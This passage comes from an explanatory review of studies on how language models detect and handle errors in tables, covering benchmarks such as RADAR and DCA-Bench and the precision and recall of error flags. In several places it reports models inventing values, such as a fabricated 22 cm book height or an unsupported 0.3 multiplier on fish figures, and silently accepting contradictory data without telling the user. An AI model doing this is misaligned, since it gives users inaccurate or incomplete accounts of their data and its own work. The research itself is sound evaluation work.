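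The same model recorded the volume's height as 22 cm in one record. The prompt didn't include a request for a measurement, and the model couldn't have taken one from the scans because somebody had cropped out the ruler. *SpeciMate*, which describes a tool for reading labels on biological specimens, reports the related fault that language models sometimes insert generic placeholders. An invented 22 cm is worse than an obvious placeholder because it is an ordinary height for a book.

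Arana-Catania and Jefferies write that wrong dates seemed particularly common, but they don't give a rate. Their scores compare the wording or meaning of a whole record with the library's own card, so a wrong year has little effect on the scores. They found the date problem by reading the records, and warn that plausible errors like these are difficult to detect.

There is some evidence that chatbots are getting better at flagging problems instead of silently guessing. Han, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Models Getting Better at Cataloging?*, gave seven publications to ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini, and repeated the test about eight months later with updated versions. In the second round, the models generally wrote "N/A" or "Not Available" when information was missing instead of inventing it. When they were unsure how to transcribe something, they often explained their choice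 in the record, as a professional cataloguer might. However, the sample is small, they don't report how often the models did these things, and the examples aren't about dates.

### Blanks, agreement and rescued data

A model that leaves an unreadable value blank at least shows that something is missing. *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026) compared a small language model, Qwen3-8B, with fixed text-matching rules on scanned pottery records. When the scanning software had garbled a technical term, the rules tended to leave the field empty, while the language model chose the closest term from the permitted vocabulary. These fields described things like the form of a pot, not dates, but a garbled year could cause the same problem.

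As an alternative to asking a model how confident it is, the pottery study also checked whether all four combinations of two text-recognition models and the two extraction methods gave the same answer. When they did, the answer was correct 98.7% of the time. Agreement looks much more useful than the chatbots' ratings of their own work, although it can't reveal an assumption that every system shares. For example, all the chatbots in the DPLA trial took "[c1912]" to mean about 1912.

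Scientists who recover measurements from old records face similar problems with units and missing values. Many trials in this field test only transcription. *Robot Rainfall Rescue*, for instance, compares AI readings of old rainfall sheets with figures transcribed by people. This comparison shows how often the AI is right, but not whether it reports a doubtful figure.

Ferguson, Cape and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Evaluating LLMs for Efficient and Responsible Data Rescue*, come closer to separating the two. They had already cleaned a set of Scottish cloud and rain chemistry measurements by hand and published it, then repeated the work with free versions of Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude. They report that the models helped with several tasks, including identifying problems in files. But they conclude that people still have to resolve ambiguous variables and units, and decide whether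 a missing measurement was lost or was never meant to be taken.

That division of labour makes sense, because the file may contain enough information to raise a question but not to answer it. But the evidence for it is thin. The team used one small dataset, ran each prompt once, and didn't report in their presentation how many problems each model found or missed. They advise users to tell the model explicitly to support its answers with evidence and not to guess.

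For comparison, *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a paper on a collection of digitised books from Harvard Library, deals with many of the same date problems in its analysis of when the books were published. It lists the dates excluded as invalid: empty ones, 9999, and any containing a letter, such as "18uu" for an unknown year in the 1800s. The analysis also excludes periodicals, whose date fields usually cover the life of the whole publication. Excluding "18uu" loses some information, since the century is known, but a reader who would rather keep those books can see that they are missing.

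## How well models find errors when asked to look

In the library trial, the chatbots only had to judge a list of dates. Other researchers have run similar tests on whole tables. They usually add errors to sound data, tell a model to find or fix them, and compare its answer with their own list of the errors. Because the model has no other task, these tests show roughly what it can detect when it is looking for errors.

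### Ten models and a customer table

*Can LLMs Serve as a Data Error Detection Engine?* (Plazotta and Klettke, University of Regensburg, 2026) tested ten models on 48 datasets. Thirty-six of the datasets were lists of colours, car brands or capital cities, with unrelated words such as "tree" and "dinner" mixed in. The other twelve were versions of an invented customer table with ten columns.

The researchers planted five kinds of contradiction in the customer table: a street that isn't in the city, a city that isn't in the country, a phone prefix from another country, an age that doesn't fit the birth date, and an age group that doesn't fit the age. They pasted the table into the prompt as text and told the models to focus on logical errors across columns.

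Six of the models were commercial: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1. The averages below come from their individual results and show the share of planted errors found, with the number planted in brackets. A table of 1,000 cells has 100 customers.

| Size of table | 0.1% of cells wrong | 1% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cells | 100% (1) | 88% (10) | 82% (100) |
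| 10,000 cells | 100% (10) | 90% (100) | 74% (1,000) |
| 20,000 cells | 100% (20) | 68% (200) | 72% (2,000) |

(The last figure leaves out Haiku 4.5, whose run failed. The paper's text gives 91% for the lowest error rate, which doesn't match its own table.)

Plazotta and Klettke conclude that accuracy falls as datasets and error rates grow. But at a fixed error rate, a larger table also contains more errors for the model to list. When there were ten errors, the models found 88% of them in a small table and all of them in one ten times larger. When there were a hundred, they found 82% in the smaller table and 90% in the larger one. So up to 10,000 cells, the models seem to have had more trouble with the number of errors than with the size of the table.

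At 20,000 cells and a 1% error rate, the average drops to 68%. More than half of that drop is due to GPT-5.1, which went from finding every error to finding 30% of them. Opus 4.5 still found every error. A score from one table deserves some caution, because *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* reports that changing how a table is presented can change which errors a model finds, even if the correct answer stays the same.

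The four open models, which users can run on their own computers, did much worse. They found between one and seven of the ten errors in the data on 100 customers, and none finished the 20,000-cell table in time.

The paper defines accuracy as the share of planted errors that a model found, so a model that reported every cell as an error would have scored 100%. The paper mentions that some models listed words that weren't in the data, but it gives no figures for correct values that models reported as errors.

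### What false alarms cost

Two measures are needed to catch a model like that:

recall = planted errors the model flagged / all planted errors

precision = planted errors the model flagged / everything it flagged

In *Detecting and Cleaning Errors in Personal Contact Information with Large Language Models*, Glock, Dominka-Kiss and colleagues (2025) worked with Austrian Post to test how well language models find errors in customer records. They tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, giving them one record per prompt. They combined real Austrian addresses with fictional people to make batches of 5,000 records, then planted eight types of error, from stray characters to postcodes that belong to another city. They also tested some of the models on a dataset from the company.

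For first names, the models had an average recall of 0.8 and an average precision of 0.5. If a company had 10,000 customers and the wrong first name on file for 1,000 of them, a model with these scores would flag 1,600 names, of which 800 would be errors and 800 false alarms. An employee who spent half a minute on each flag would need more than 13 hours to check them all, and would spend half of that time on correct names.

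Now suppose that only 100 names are wrong. If the model flags sound names at the same rate as before, about one in eleven, it finds 80 errors and raises 880 false alarms. The employee now spends six minutes for each error found instead of one, and will probably stop reading the flags carefully long before the end. (The fall in precision may be milder in practice. Glock and colleagues found that overall scores changed little as they raised the level of damage from 2.5% to 40%.)

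Most of their results are F1 scores, which combine the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model had an F1 score of 0.98 for the country column, where very few values are valid, but only 0.08 for email addresses. F1 lies between precision and recall, and recall was generally the higher of the two in this study, so more than nine in ten email flags were probably false alarms.

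Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the models' knowledge. The models rejected the phone number 77712 as too short, although some old Austrian numbers are that short. Other false alarms occurred in columns linked to a real error. When a dialling code read "68=6", the models flagged it, but they also flagged the country code and phone number next to it, which were correct.

But some of the "false alarms" were sensible. The researchers had generated the records partly at random, so one Austrian customer had an email address at a domain associated with the French government. Nobody had planted this as an error, so flagging it lowered the model's score, though a clerk might well want to know about it. The models also found an unplanted error in the company's data, a record with the street, city and postcode in each other's columns, and one model suggested the correct order.

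Precision scores can also leave out bad repairs. *TabClean* (2026), which tests a system for cleaning tables, counts a false positive only when the system changes a correct cell. If the system replaces a wrong value with another wrong value, the paper counts that as a missed error. A system could therefore make such replacements for half the errors in a table and still have perfect precision.

### One cell, one row or the whole column

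Even obvious errors are harder for models to find in longer lists. In the Regensburg lists, the commercial models found every unrelated word among 100 entries, and only Haiku 4.5 missed any among 1,000. When a tenth of the entries in a 10,000-entry list of car brands were unrelated words, GPT-5 mini found just 17% of them. A short program that compared each entry with a list of car brands would have found them all.

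In *Lost in the Pipeline* (2025), Spreafico, Tassini and colleagues took 100 rows of American property data and introduced outliers, inconsistent formats, missing values and duplicates, damaging 10%, 30% or 50% of the data. They tested five general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two smaller models specialised for tables. They checked the answers by hand against lists of what a good answer should contain.

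The general-purpose models noticed empty cells but struggled when a missing value appeared as a dash or an impossible number, such as −1 bedrooms. They also found exact duplicates but almost never found a duplicate that contained a typing error. Users need more help with the second kind, because pandas can find exact duplicates with one command. The specialised models did worse on every task.

Other errors show up only when a model compares columns. *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* tested this with damaged records of 408 Titanic passengers. The researchers changed half of the surviving women to "male" but left "Miss" or "Mrs" in their names, and they changed the ages of half of the married women who died to between two and eight. They also damaged 9,160 rows on meat consumption by country and 100,000 hotel bookings.

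In this study, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash worked as code agents. They could submit a cleaned table repeatedly, and each time the software trained a prediction model on it and returned that model's score on sound data. The score measures how much the cleaning helped, not how many errors the agent found, so the researchers also read the agents' working. The agents did best on the Titanic data, and the researchers concluded that the agents could find and fix errors visible in a single value or row.

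The agents struggled with errors spread over many rows. In the hotel data, the researchers added ten days to every 2016 "lead time", the number of days between booking and arrival, and no agent noticed. The change made no value impossible, as with the Excel dates that all moved by four years and a day. Comparing the average lead time in each year might have exposed the shift, but the agents rarely went beyond simple initial checks.

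With the standard budget, every agent improved the hotel score by less than 1%. The researchers also gave two data scientists an hour on each dataset, and neither improved the hotel score, so the problem was hard for people too. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had ten times the budget, its improvement rose from 0.08% to 1.9%, so the agents may have failed partly because they had too little time to explore.

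There is little evidence yet on whether newer models are better at finding errors when asked. *SleuthBench* (2026) asks six recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to find hidden patterns in 1,000-row tables using Python, and describes the task as still challenging. Finding these patterns takes the same kind of comparison across rows as finding errors, though the patterns themselves are not errors.

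A model can also need knowledge that isn't in the table. Between 70% and 90% of the errors that models missed in the Regensburg customer table were streets in the wrong city. The models had no such trouble matching cities to countries, presumably because they know far more about cities than about streets. Glock and colleagues also found that their models often didn't check whether a street was in the city, even though the prompt told them to consider all the columns together. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) studies how far data cleaning by language models depends on what they already know.

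A model can know enough to notice an error but not enough to correct it. In the meat data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that the fish consumption figures for landlocked countries such as Afghanistan and Nepal were implausibly high. It then multiplied them by 0.3, a number with no basis in the data. If an agent did this before calculating an average and didn't mention it, the user wouldn't know that the average relied on a guess.

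A model can cover a whole column by writing checks instead of reading the values. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (Akella, Narayanam and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model writes rules, such as "the state must be a valid two-letter code", and another turns them into Python code that checks every row. On a table about bicycle hire, the system's F1 score was 0.82 or 0.83 whether 10%, 20% or 30% of the cells were wrong. On a table of census data, it fell from 0.94 to 0.63 as the share of wrong cells rose.

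However, a bad rule can flag thousands of correct rows. Akella and colleagues added a filter to discard rules that are too narrow, such as one that requires every latitude to lie between 40.71271 and 40.71279. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that cleaning agents in general still lack effective safeguards against made-up corrections.

### Dates of birth

None of these studies reports a score for ambiguous dates like 03/04/2025, but two include birth dates. In the Austrian Post study, F1 for detecting wrong birth dates in the generated records ranged from 0.11 for Llama 4 to 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. On the company's data, Llama 4 scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 (0.63 versus 0.17), so neither result alone is a sound basis for choosing a model for its skill with dates.

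Low scores are unsurprising here because the Austrian table has no age column. If a birth date of 12 May 1971 is recorded as 12 May 1917, nothing else in the record contradicts it. The Regensburg table has an age column, and the models seem to have done much better there. Wrong ages were one of four kinds of error that together made up only 10–30% of the misses. We can't calculate an exact detection rate because the paper doesn't report how many wrong ages were planted.

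The models were even worse at correcting birth dates, and all three that Glock and colleagues tested on the company's data scored zero. For columns like this, the models sometimes explained the correct format and recommended that somebody investigate, without suggesting a value. That gets no credit in a test of repairs, but it is the right response when nobody can work out the birth date from the record.

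### How much the request gives away

All these results depend on how clearly the request points to the problem. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DCA-Bench* with 221 real problems from eight platforms for sharing datasets, such as Kaggle and Hugging Face. In one case, the documentation listed 194 stories, but the dataset contained only 190.

The researchers gave each model the files with one of four levels of hint. GPT-4o then judged whether the model had identified the known problem. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 90 of the 92 answers checked.

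| Hint | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 20% | 16% | 30% |
| General description of the problem | 27% | 42% | 40% | 52% |
| Also names the files | 35% | 48% | 40% | 52% |
| Also gives part of the context | 67% | 76% | 76% | 73% |

A general description of the problem, without its location, raised the success rate by 16 to 24 percentage points. So in many cases the models could recognise the problem but didn't look for it without a hint. Even with the fullest hint, which gives away part of the answer, the best result was 78%, from a version of DeepSeek-R1 that also had reference material on dataset quality.

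DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers. Without a hint, it found almost twice as many problems as DeepSeek-V3, but with the fullest hint it found slightly fewer. This suggests that reasoning helps most when the model has to decide where to look. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on errors in financial documents and also found a large benefit from reasoning, which raised Qwen3-14B's F1 score on the English documents from 24% to 45%. Even so, the models generally found fewer than half of the errors.

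The models tested in *DCA-Bench* are now old, and its scoring gave them no credit for real problems that weren't on its list. But other studies also found that the request affects how well models do. In the study of training data, hints generally helped the agents, but when a hint named a column without explaining what was wrong with it, an agent sometimes applied a bad repair to a column it would otherwise have left alone.

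Spreafico and colleagues used two prompts to ask the model for the same work. One asked for "data cleaning" on the property table, which should include looking for outliers, and the other asked for "outlier detection" by name. Completeness in this table is the share of the necessary work that the answer covered, and F1 measures how well the model picked out the planted outliers.

| Model | Completeness on outliers, asked for data cleaning | Completeness, asked for outlier detection | F1, asked for outlier detection |
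|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 100% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27% | 100% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 100% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 100% | 0.66 |

When asked to clean the table, GPT-4o did not look for outliers at all, though a user might reasonably have assumed that it had checked for impossible prices. Explicitly asking for outliers fixed this, but most of the models were still poor at picking out the right values.

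Models can do much better when asked a narrow question with a definite answer. Van Renen, Rengert and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data Preparation for CSV Files with LLMs*, asked GPT-5.2 whether the first row of a file contained column names or data. They used it only for the 3,335 cases that simpler methods had left undecided, and it got 12 wrong.

Someone who asks for the average house price doesn't ask any of these questions. In the study of training data, the agents were even told in the prompt that the dataset contained errors. A high score on such a test shows that a model can recognise an error when asked to look for one, but the same model might average a faulty column without mentioning it. A model might also miss an error in a general search but find it during an ordinary calculation, such as working out the clinic's session lengths.

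## Planted errors and the accuracy of the answer

People usually give a language model a table because they want a question answered, not a list of errors. To imitate this, researchers can plant an error in a sound table, ask an ordinary question about the data, and check whether the model still answers correctly. Gu and colleagues built the RADAR benchmark this way in 2025. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a study that reuses RADAR's tables to separate two possible causes of a wrong answer, failing to find an error and failing to deal with it.

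### How RADAR sets the right answer

Twelve data scientists chose 27 public tables on subjects such as taxi rides, nurses' pay and long-distance running. They cleaned the tables by hand and wrote 53 questions about them. For each question, a team of experts then wrote two kinds of program. The first is an answer function, f, which calculates the answer to a question Q from any table with the right columns. The second is a perturbation function, g, which takes the clean table T and produces two new ones:

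g(T, Q) = (T_p, T_r)

T_p is the perturbed table, with errors planted in it. T_r is the recovered table, which is what T_p should look like once somebody has dealt with the errors properly. The right answer is

A = f(Q, T_r)

The model receives only T_p and Q, and it passes if its answer matches A, which can differ from the answer for the original table. If a planted error destroys a value that nobody could work out from the remaining data, the recovered table leaves out that row, and the model should too.

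Each perturbation function plants one of five types of error:

- missing data, meaning empty cells
- bad values, which are placeholders and obvious mistakes such as −1 or #REF!
- outliers, such as a taxi fare of $10,000 for a short ride
- inconsistent formatting, such as "22 lbs" in a column of plain numbers
- inconsistent logic, meaning contradictions between cells, such as a body mass index that doesn't fit the person's height and weight

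The function damages at least one row and at most 10% of them, and it targets values needed to answer the question. If the question is about taxi rides longer than six miles, for example, some of the damaged rides must be longer than six miles. Applying f to the faulty table should therefore give a wrong answer or none. This avoids the problem with the clinic's median fee, which was £45 whether or not the model had noticed the 9999.

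RADAR scores answers by exact match. Text and whole numbers must be identical to A, and decimals may differ by one in the last place. The main results come from 313 tables, 53 of them clean. Each table has ten columns and about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One taxi table of this size has 171 rows.

### The couples in the films

One of the tables lists couples in films, with the actors' birth years and a column for their age difference. The task is to find the average age difference among couples in which the man is at least 15 years older than the woman. There are 53 such couples, and their age differences add up to 1,112 years, so the right answer is 20.98 years.

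In the version with outliers, five of these couples have impossible age differences.

| Film | Man born | Woman born | Difference in the table | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An American in Paris* | 1912 | 1931 | 105 | 19 |
| *Rock of Ages* | 1962 | 1978 | 102 | 16 |
| *Surrogates* | 1955 | 1979 | 110 | 24 |
| *Runaway Bride* | 1949 | 1967 | 104 | 18 |
| *Raging Bull* | 1943 | 1960 | 103 | 17 |

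Each planted value is 86 years too high. A model that averages the column as it stands will answer 29.09. If it notices the five values and drops those rows, it will answer 21.21. That is much closer to the correct answer, but RADAR counts it as wrong because the model could have recalculated the differences from the birth years in the table.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved this task without code. It found all five errors and recalculated the differences from the birth years. It then added up the 53 values incorrectly and got an average of 21.25, but checked its sum and corrected the average to 20.98. Without that check, it would have scored zero despite repairing every error.

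Gemini listed the five films in its reply, with the value it had used for each. This flagged the problem well, but it did not affect the score.

GPT-4.1 showed the reverse on a table of Olympic medallists in which three gold-medal winners had an age of −1. It found all three errors, and its working described replacing each one with the athlete's average age in their other gold-medal rows. But other rows for the same athletes at the same Games gave their exact ages. GPT-4.1's answer of 24.47 was wrong, so it scored zero.

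### Accuracy with code

These figures are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models that Gu and colleagues tested as code agents in 2025.

| Model | Clean | Missing data | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 39.6 | 47.2 | 64.6 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
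| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| o3-mini | 75.5 | 43.4 | 43.4 | 33.3 | 79.2 | 25.0 |

o4-mini answered every question correctly on the clean tables, but its accuracy fell to 79.2% with inconsistent formatting and 41.1% with logical contradictions. The paper's introduction says that its performance "drops by 59%" on faulty tables. That is the drop for contradictions alone, in percentage points. Averaged over the five types of error, o4-mini scored 62%, a drop of 38 points.

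Contradictions were the hardest type for four of these five models, probably because a model has to compare columns to notice them.

The question about the running data is how many runners finished between midnight and noon, and the planted error shifts some finish times by 12 hours. One man started at 08:00 and ran for 25 hours and 31 minutes, so he must have finished at 09:31 the next morning, but the table gives 21:31. Working without code, o3-mini used the table's finish times and left him out of its count. Its explanation doesn't mention the contradiction, which makes this a clear case of silent acceptance.

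The models also did worse on some repairs than others. Gu and colleagues compared 102 tables in which the model had to work out a replacement value, excluding formatting errors, with 105 in which it had to drop the faulty rows. With code, o4-mini scored 44.8% on replacement and 67.6% on dropping, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 31.4% and 66.7%. The difference was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 56.2% and 62.4%, and o3-mini did poorly on both.

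In pandas, one short command removes every row with an empty cell. The researchers found that models with code often apply general routines like this without identifying the exact problem. A correct answer in RADAR is better evidence that a model noticed the problem than the clinic's median fee was, but it isn't proof, because a model may drop a row as a routine step when that happens to be the right response.

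The same habits can damage sound data. On a clean table that recorded an object's movements, Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated the speeds and then used a standard statistical rule to remove the most extreme ones. All the movements were reasonable, so removing those speeds made the average wrong. Acting on false alarms like this may help explain why Gemini scored only 84.9% on clean tables.

Some wrong answers have nothing to do with data quality. In one run, o4-mini's code correctly calculated an average of 52,786 nurses per state, but the model recalculated the figure in its own reasoning and submitted 51,738.

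This is a much bigger problem without code. When GPT-4.1 had to find the average taxi fare per mile from 171 clean rows, it calculated the fare per mile for ten rows, averaged those to get 6.80, and then guessed 7.13 for the whole table. It answered only 17% of the clean tables correctly under direct prompting, so its scores on faulty tables are a very poor measure of how it handles errors. On tables twice as long (16,000 tokens), accuracy under direct prompting fell almost to zero, while the code agents' accuracy stayed about the same.

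To reduce the effect of bad arithmetic, the researchers also looked at just the questions that each model had answered correctly on the clean table. Accuracy still fell for every model when they added contradictions, both with and without code.

### What the prompt gave away

Gu and colleagues told every model to watch for all five types of error. Their prompt included a description and examples of each type. Two of the examples, 9999 as a placeholder and an end time before a start time, are also among the problems in the clinic's table. They also told each model to correct faulty values where it safely could and otherwise to discard the row.

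RADAR's introduction describes knowing whether models can handle such problems "without explicit instruction" as key, but the experiments don't test this because every prompt includes the instruction. A user who uploads a spreadsheet and asks for an average is unlikely to list five things that might be wrong with it. In other studies, hints helped models find errors, so RADAR's scores probably overestimate how well the same models would do for this user.

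The scores also can't be converted into flag rates. o4-mini scored 41.1% on contradictions, but it could have flagged all of them or none. Measuring its flag rate would require a test that scores the flag separately from the answer.

RADAR also excludes problems with more than one plausible correction, because each table needs a single right answer. That rules out a date like 03/04/2025. The badly formatted dates it does contain have only one sensible reading. For example, a table of traffic violations given to o4-mini included "- 08/27/2019", where the only fault is a stray hyphen.

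### Where the faulty rows are

RADAR's scores show that models often give wrong answers on faulty tables, but not whether they missed the error or found it and handled it badly. To investigate, Zhang and colleagues first needed to know exactly where the errors were, so four paid students and one of the researchers checked 154 faulty tables by hand and recorded every critical row.

A critical row is a row with at least one critical cell, meaning an error that can affect the answer to the question. In the film table, the five rows with impossible age differences are critical. (In 13 of the 154 tables, the reviewers found no critical rows at all. The planted errors are supposed to change the answer, so a few of RADAR's tasks may not work as intended.)

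In the first experiment, the models had to list the rows with errors that mattered to the question, without answering it. Error detection was therefore the stated task, as in the tests on customer records. The study's main measure is the complete discovery rate:

complete discovery rate = 100 × (tables in which the model named every critical row) / (all tables tested)

This measure is strict about missed errors, since a model that finds four of the five bad rows in the film table gets no credit, but it does not penalise a model for also naming sound rows.

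The researchers took 60 of the tables and moved the critical rows, as a block, to five positions from the front of the table to the back. They repeated this with three different orders of the other rows, which gave 900 arrangements. The values, the question and the right answer stayed the same throughout. They tested three models in August and September 2026, with these complete discovery rates:

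| Model | Direct prompting, front | Direct prompting, back | Code agent, front | Code agent, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% | 68.9% | 72.2% |

With direct prompting, moving the same faulty rows from the front to the back raised the discovery rate by 12 to 17 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain. With code, the increases were between 3 and 7 points, and the 95% confidence intervals all included zero, so position may not matter there.

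Not all the models improved steadily as the planted error moved towards the back. MiniMax-M2.5 reached 60.6% at the second of the five positions and did no better after that, so its problem seems to be with errors at the very top. GPT-5 Mini improved at every step, though by less than a percentage point at the last one. The study treats the models as black boxes and doesn't explain why the error's position has this effect.

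(MiniMax's low scores with code are partly a matter of format. It made invalid submissions for 207 of the 900 arrangements, and the researchers counted each of these as a failure to find the errors.)

Spreading the critical rows out also made them harder to find. With direct prompting, complete discovery was 16.2 points lower for Qwen Plus when the rows were far apart than when they were together, 9.6 points lower for MiniMax and 7.9 points lower for GPT-5 Mini. With code, the drops were again much smaller and less certain.

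Qwen Plus still found most of the errors in the spread-out tables. The average share of critical rows it named fell only from 82% to 77%, while its complete discovery rate fell from 72% to 56%. It was more likely to miss one or two rows than all of them, but missing even one can make the answer wrong. If a model corrects only four of the five outliers in the film table, the average is 22.60 instead of 20.98.

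Someone who pastes a spreadsheet into a prompt may therefore get a different list of errors after sorting it by another column. The study's proposed remedy is based on the idea that checking the same table again in a different order could find errors that the first check missed.

### Marked cells and repaired tables

Suppose a model already knew where every relevant error was. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this would help by preparing three versions of each of the 154 tables:

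1. The original version contained the planted errors, with no indication of where they were.
2. In the marked version, each critical cell had a label around its value with the word "ERROR". The prompt explained that somebody had verified these errors and that they mattered to the question. It told the model to correct a marked value if the table supported a reliable replacement, and otherwise to exclude the row.
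3. In the repaired version, the reviewers' corrections were already in place, and the rows they couldn't repair were gone.

The models then answered the original question. None of the versions contained the answer. These are the percentages of correct answers with code:

| Model | Original | Marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
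| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

Marking the errors raised the three models' accuracy by 8 to 11 points, and repairing them raised it by a further 39.0 to 59.1 points. Marking therefore closed only 12% to 22% of the gap in accuracy between the original and repaired tables. Its effect is uncertain because the confidence intervals for all three models include or touch zero, but all three improved by a similar amount, so marking probably helps a little.

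The high scores on repaired tables are also evidence that RADAR's answer key is correct. The reviewers worked out their repairs from the table and used the official answer only to check the resulting calculation. On the repaired tables, models using code nearly always reached the official answer.

So the models could do the calculation, and the marked tables showed where the errors were, but the models mostly couldn't work out how to fix them. In the film table, the fix would be to calculate the age differences from the birth years. For example, GPT-4.1 found the missing ages of the Olympic medallists but filled them in from the wrong rows.

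The labels may have made some repairs harder. A label turns the number 105 into text, so a program that uses the pandas setting `errors='coerce'` would leave that row out of the average, which gives 21.21 for the film table. The study doesn't report how often this happened. The comparison also puts marking at a slight disadvantage, because the difficult work of repair had already been done in the repaired tables.

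Without code, even the repaired tables were difficult. Qwen Plus answered correctly on 29.2% of them, GPT-5 Mini on 37.0% and MiniMax on 67.5%. For Qwen Plus and GPT-5 Mini, poor arithmetic probably hides most of the benefit of good data.

Knowing where an error is may help a person more than it helped the models, which had only the table to work from. If a model tells the clinic's receptionist that session 4 ends before it starts, she may need little else to correct the record, because she can look up the appointment or ask the physiotherapist.

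A model may correctly report that five age differences are impossible and still calculate the wrong average, so an accurate list of errors doesn't show that the model handled them well.

### Inspecting shuffled copies

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy for both problems. They call it Geometry-Balanced Discovery and Intervention, and it works in four steps:

1. A program makes five copies of the table, each with its rows in a different random order.
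2. The model inspects each copy in a separate conversation and lists rows with errors that could affect the answer.
3. The program matches these rows to the original table and combines the lists. It keeps every row that the model named at least once.
4. A code agent receives the original table, the question, the combined list, and written instructions for repair. It checks each suspect row, decides whether to correct it, drop it or leave it alone, and then answers the question.

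The instructions tell the agent not to trust the list blindly, and to correct a value only if the table points to a single replacement. The agent must also test any rule on rows without errors before using it. In the film table, it could check that the age difference equals the gap between the birth years for the other couples, then use this rule to replace 105 with 19.

The researchers compared this method with an ordinary code agent on all 313 tables, including the clean ones.

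| Model | Ordinary code agent | With shuffled copies and guidance | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 54.0% | 64.9% | 10.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 41.2% | 49.5% | 8.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 32.6% | 51.1% | 18.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56.9% | 60.7% | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 59.7% | 67.7% | 8.0 |

All five models improved, though the gain for GPT-5 Mini is small enough to be due to chance. Even the best result leaves almost a third of the answers wrong.

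Part of the gain could come simply from inspecting the table five times, so the researchers also had Qwen Plus do this with the table in its original order. It found every critical row in 58.9% of the tables, compared with 78.7% when the copies were shuffled. Shuffling clearly helped it find errors, but the effect on the final answers was smaller and less certain, with accuracy rising from 60.7% to 64.9%. The improvement was largest for contradictions, where correct answers rose from 17 to 28 out of 53.

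The repair instructions helped too. Qwen Plus's accuracy was 58.5% when it had the same list from the shuffled copies but only general advice on what to do with it, 6.4 points lower than with the full instructions. Most of the detailed guidance covers missing data, bad values and formatting, which are three of RADAR's categories, so the gains might be smaller on a real file with a different kind of error, such as a wrong unit in a column header.

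Finding every planted error didn't guarantee a correct answer. Qwen Plus's combined list of errors was complete for 111 tables, but it answered the questions about 39 of them incorrectly, even with the full instructions. GLM-4.5-Air got 54 of its 94 wrong, and MiniMax got 42 of its 82 wrong. Some answers were correct even when the list was incomplete, perhaps because the code agent could see the whole table and sometimes found the remaining errors itself.

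The method adds five inspections per question and a step for the repairs. Each inspection covers the whole table, so for a table of 8,000 tokens the model reads about 40,000 extra tokens before it begins the analysis. The study gives no figures for the added expense or time. A user could reduce the extra reading by making fewer copies, since Qwen Plus reached an average complete discovery rate of 73.5% with three.

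More inspections also produce more false leads. Qwen Plus's list grew from an average of about 7 rows with one copy to 10 with five. Five copies flagged at least one suspect row in 10 of the 13 tables where the reviewers had found no critical rows. False leads matter less when an agent checks each row before changing anything, but a person given the raw list would have to do that checking.

The method also requires the agent to write a log before it answers, listing each suspect cell, the evidence, the action it chose, and the reason. This log is close to a set of flags, and a user could learn a great deal from it. But the benchmark doesn't require it, and the agent's final submission contains only the answer, so the user couldn't tell from the submission whether the agent had repaired any rows.

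### Newer models on RADAR

The tests by Zhang and colleagues also give some idea of how newer models do on RADAR, and the fairest comparison is between two DeepSeek models. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3's average across the clean tables and the five types of error was about 3% with direct prompting and about 47% with code. In 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with its reasoning mode switched off, scored 49.8% with direct prompting and 59.7% with code.

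The newer model's improvement is therefore much larger without code, where the older model's poor arithmetic was a serious handicap. With code, where the models do less of the arithmetic themselves, the gain was only 12 or 13 points. This suggests that DeepSeek's models have improved more at calculation than at handling faulty data, though two groups of researchers ran the tests and small differences in their set-ups could have affected the scores.

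None of the five newer models matched o4-mini's average of 68% from 2025 when working as an ordinary code agent. This doesn't mean that models have got worse. Gu and colleagues ran o4-mini at its highest reasoning setting, whereas models such as GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. The results don't show how the largest models of 2026 would do. (The scores in *Fail Loudly* don't help here. That paper describes a data-analysis system that is also called RADAR, but its authors tested it on other benchmarks.)

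## Whether the model tells the user

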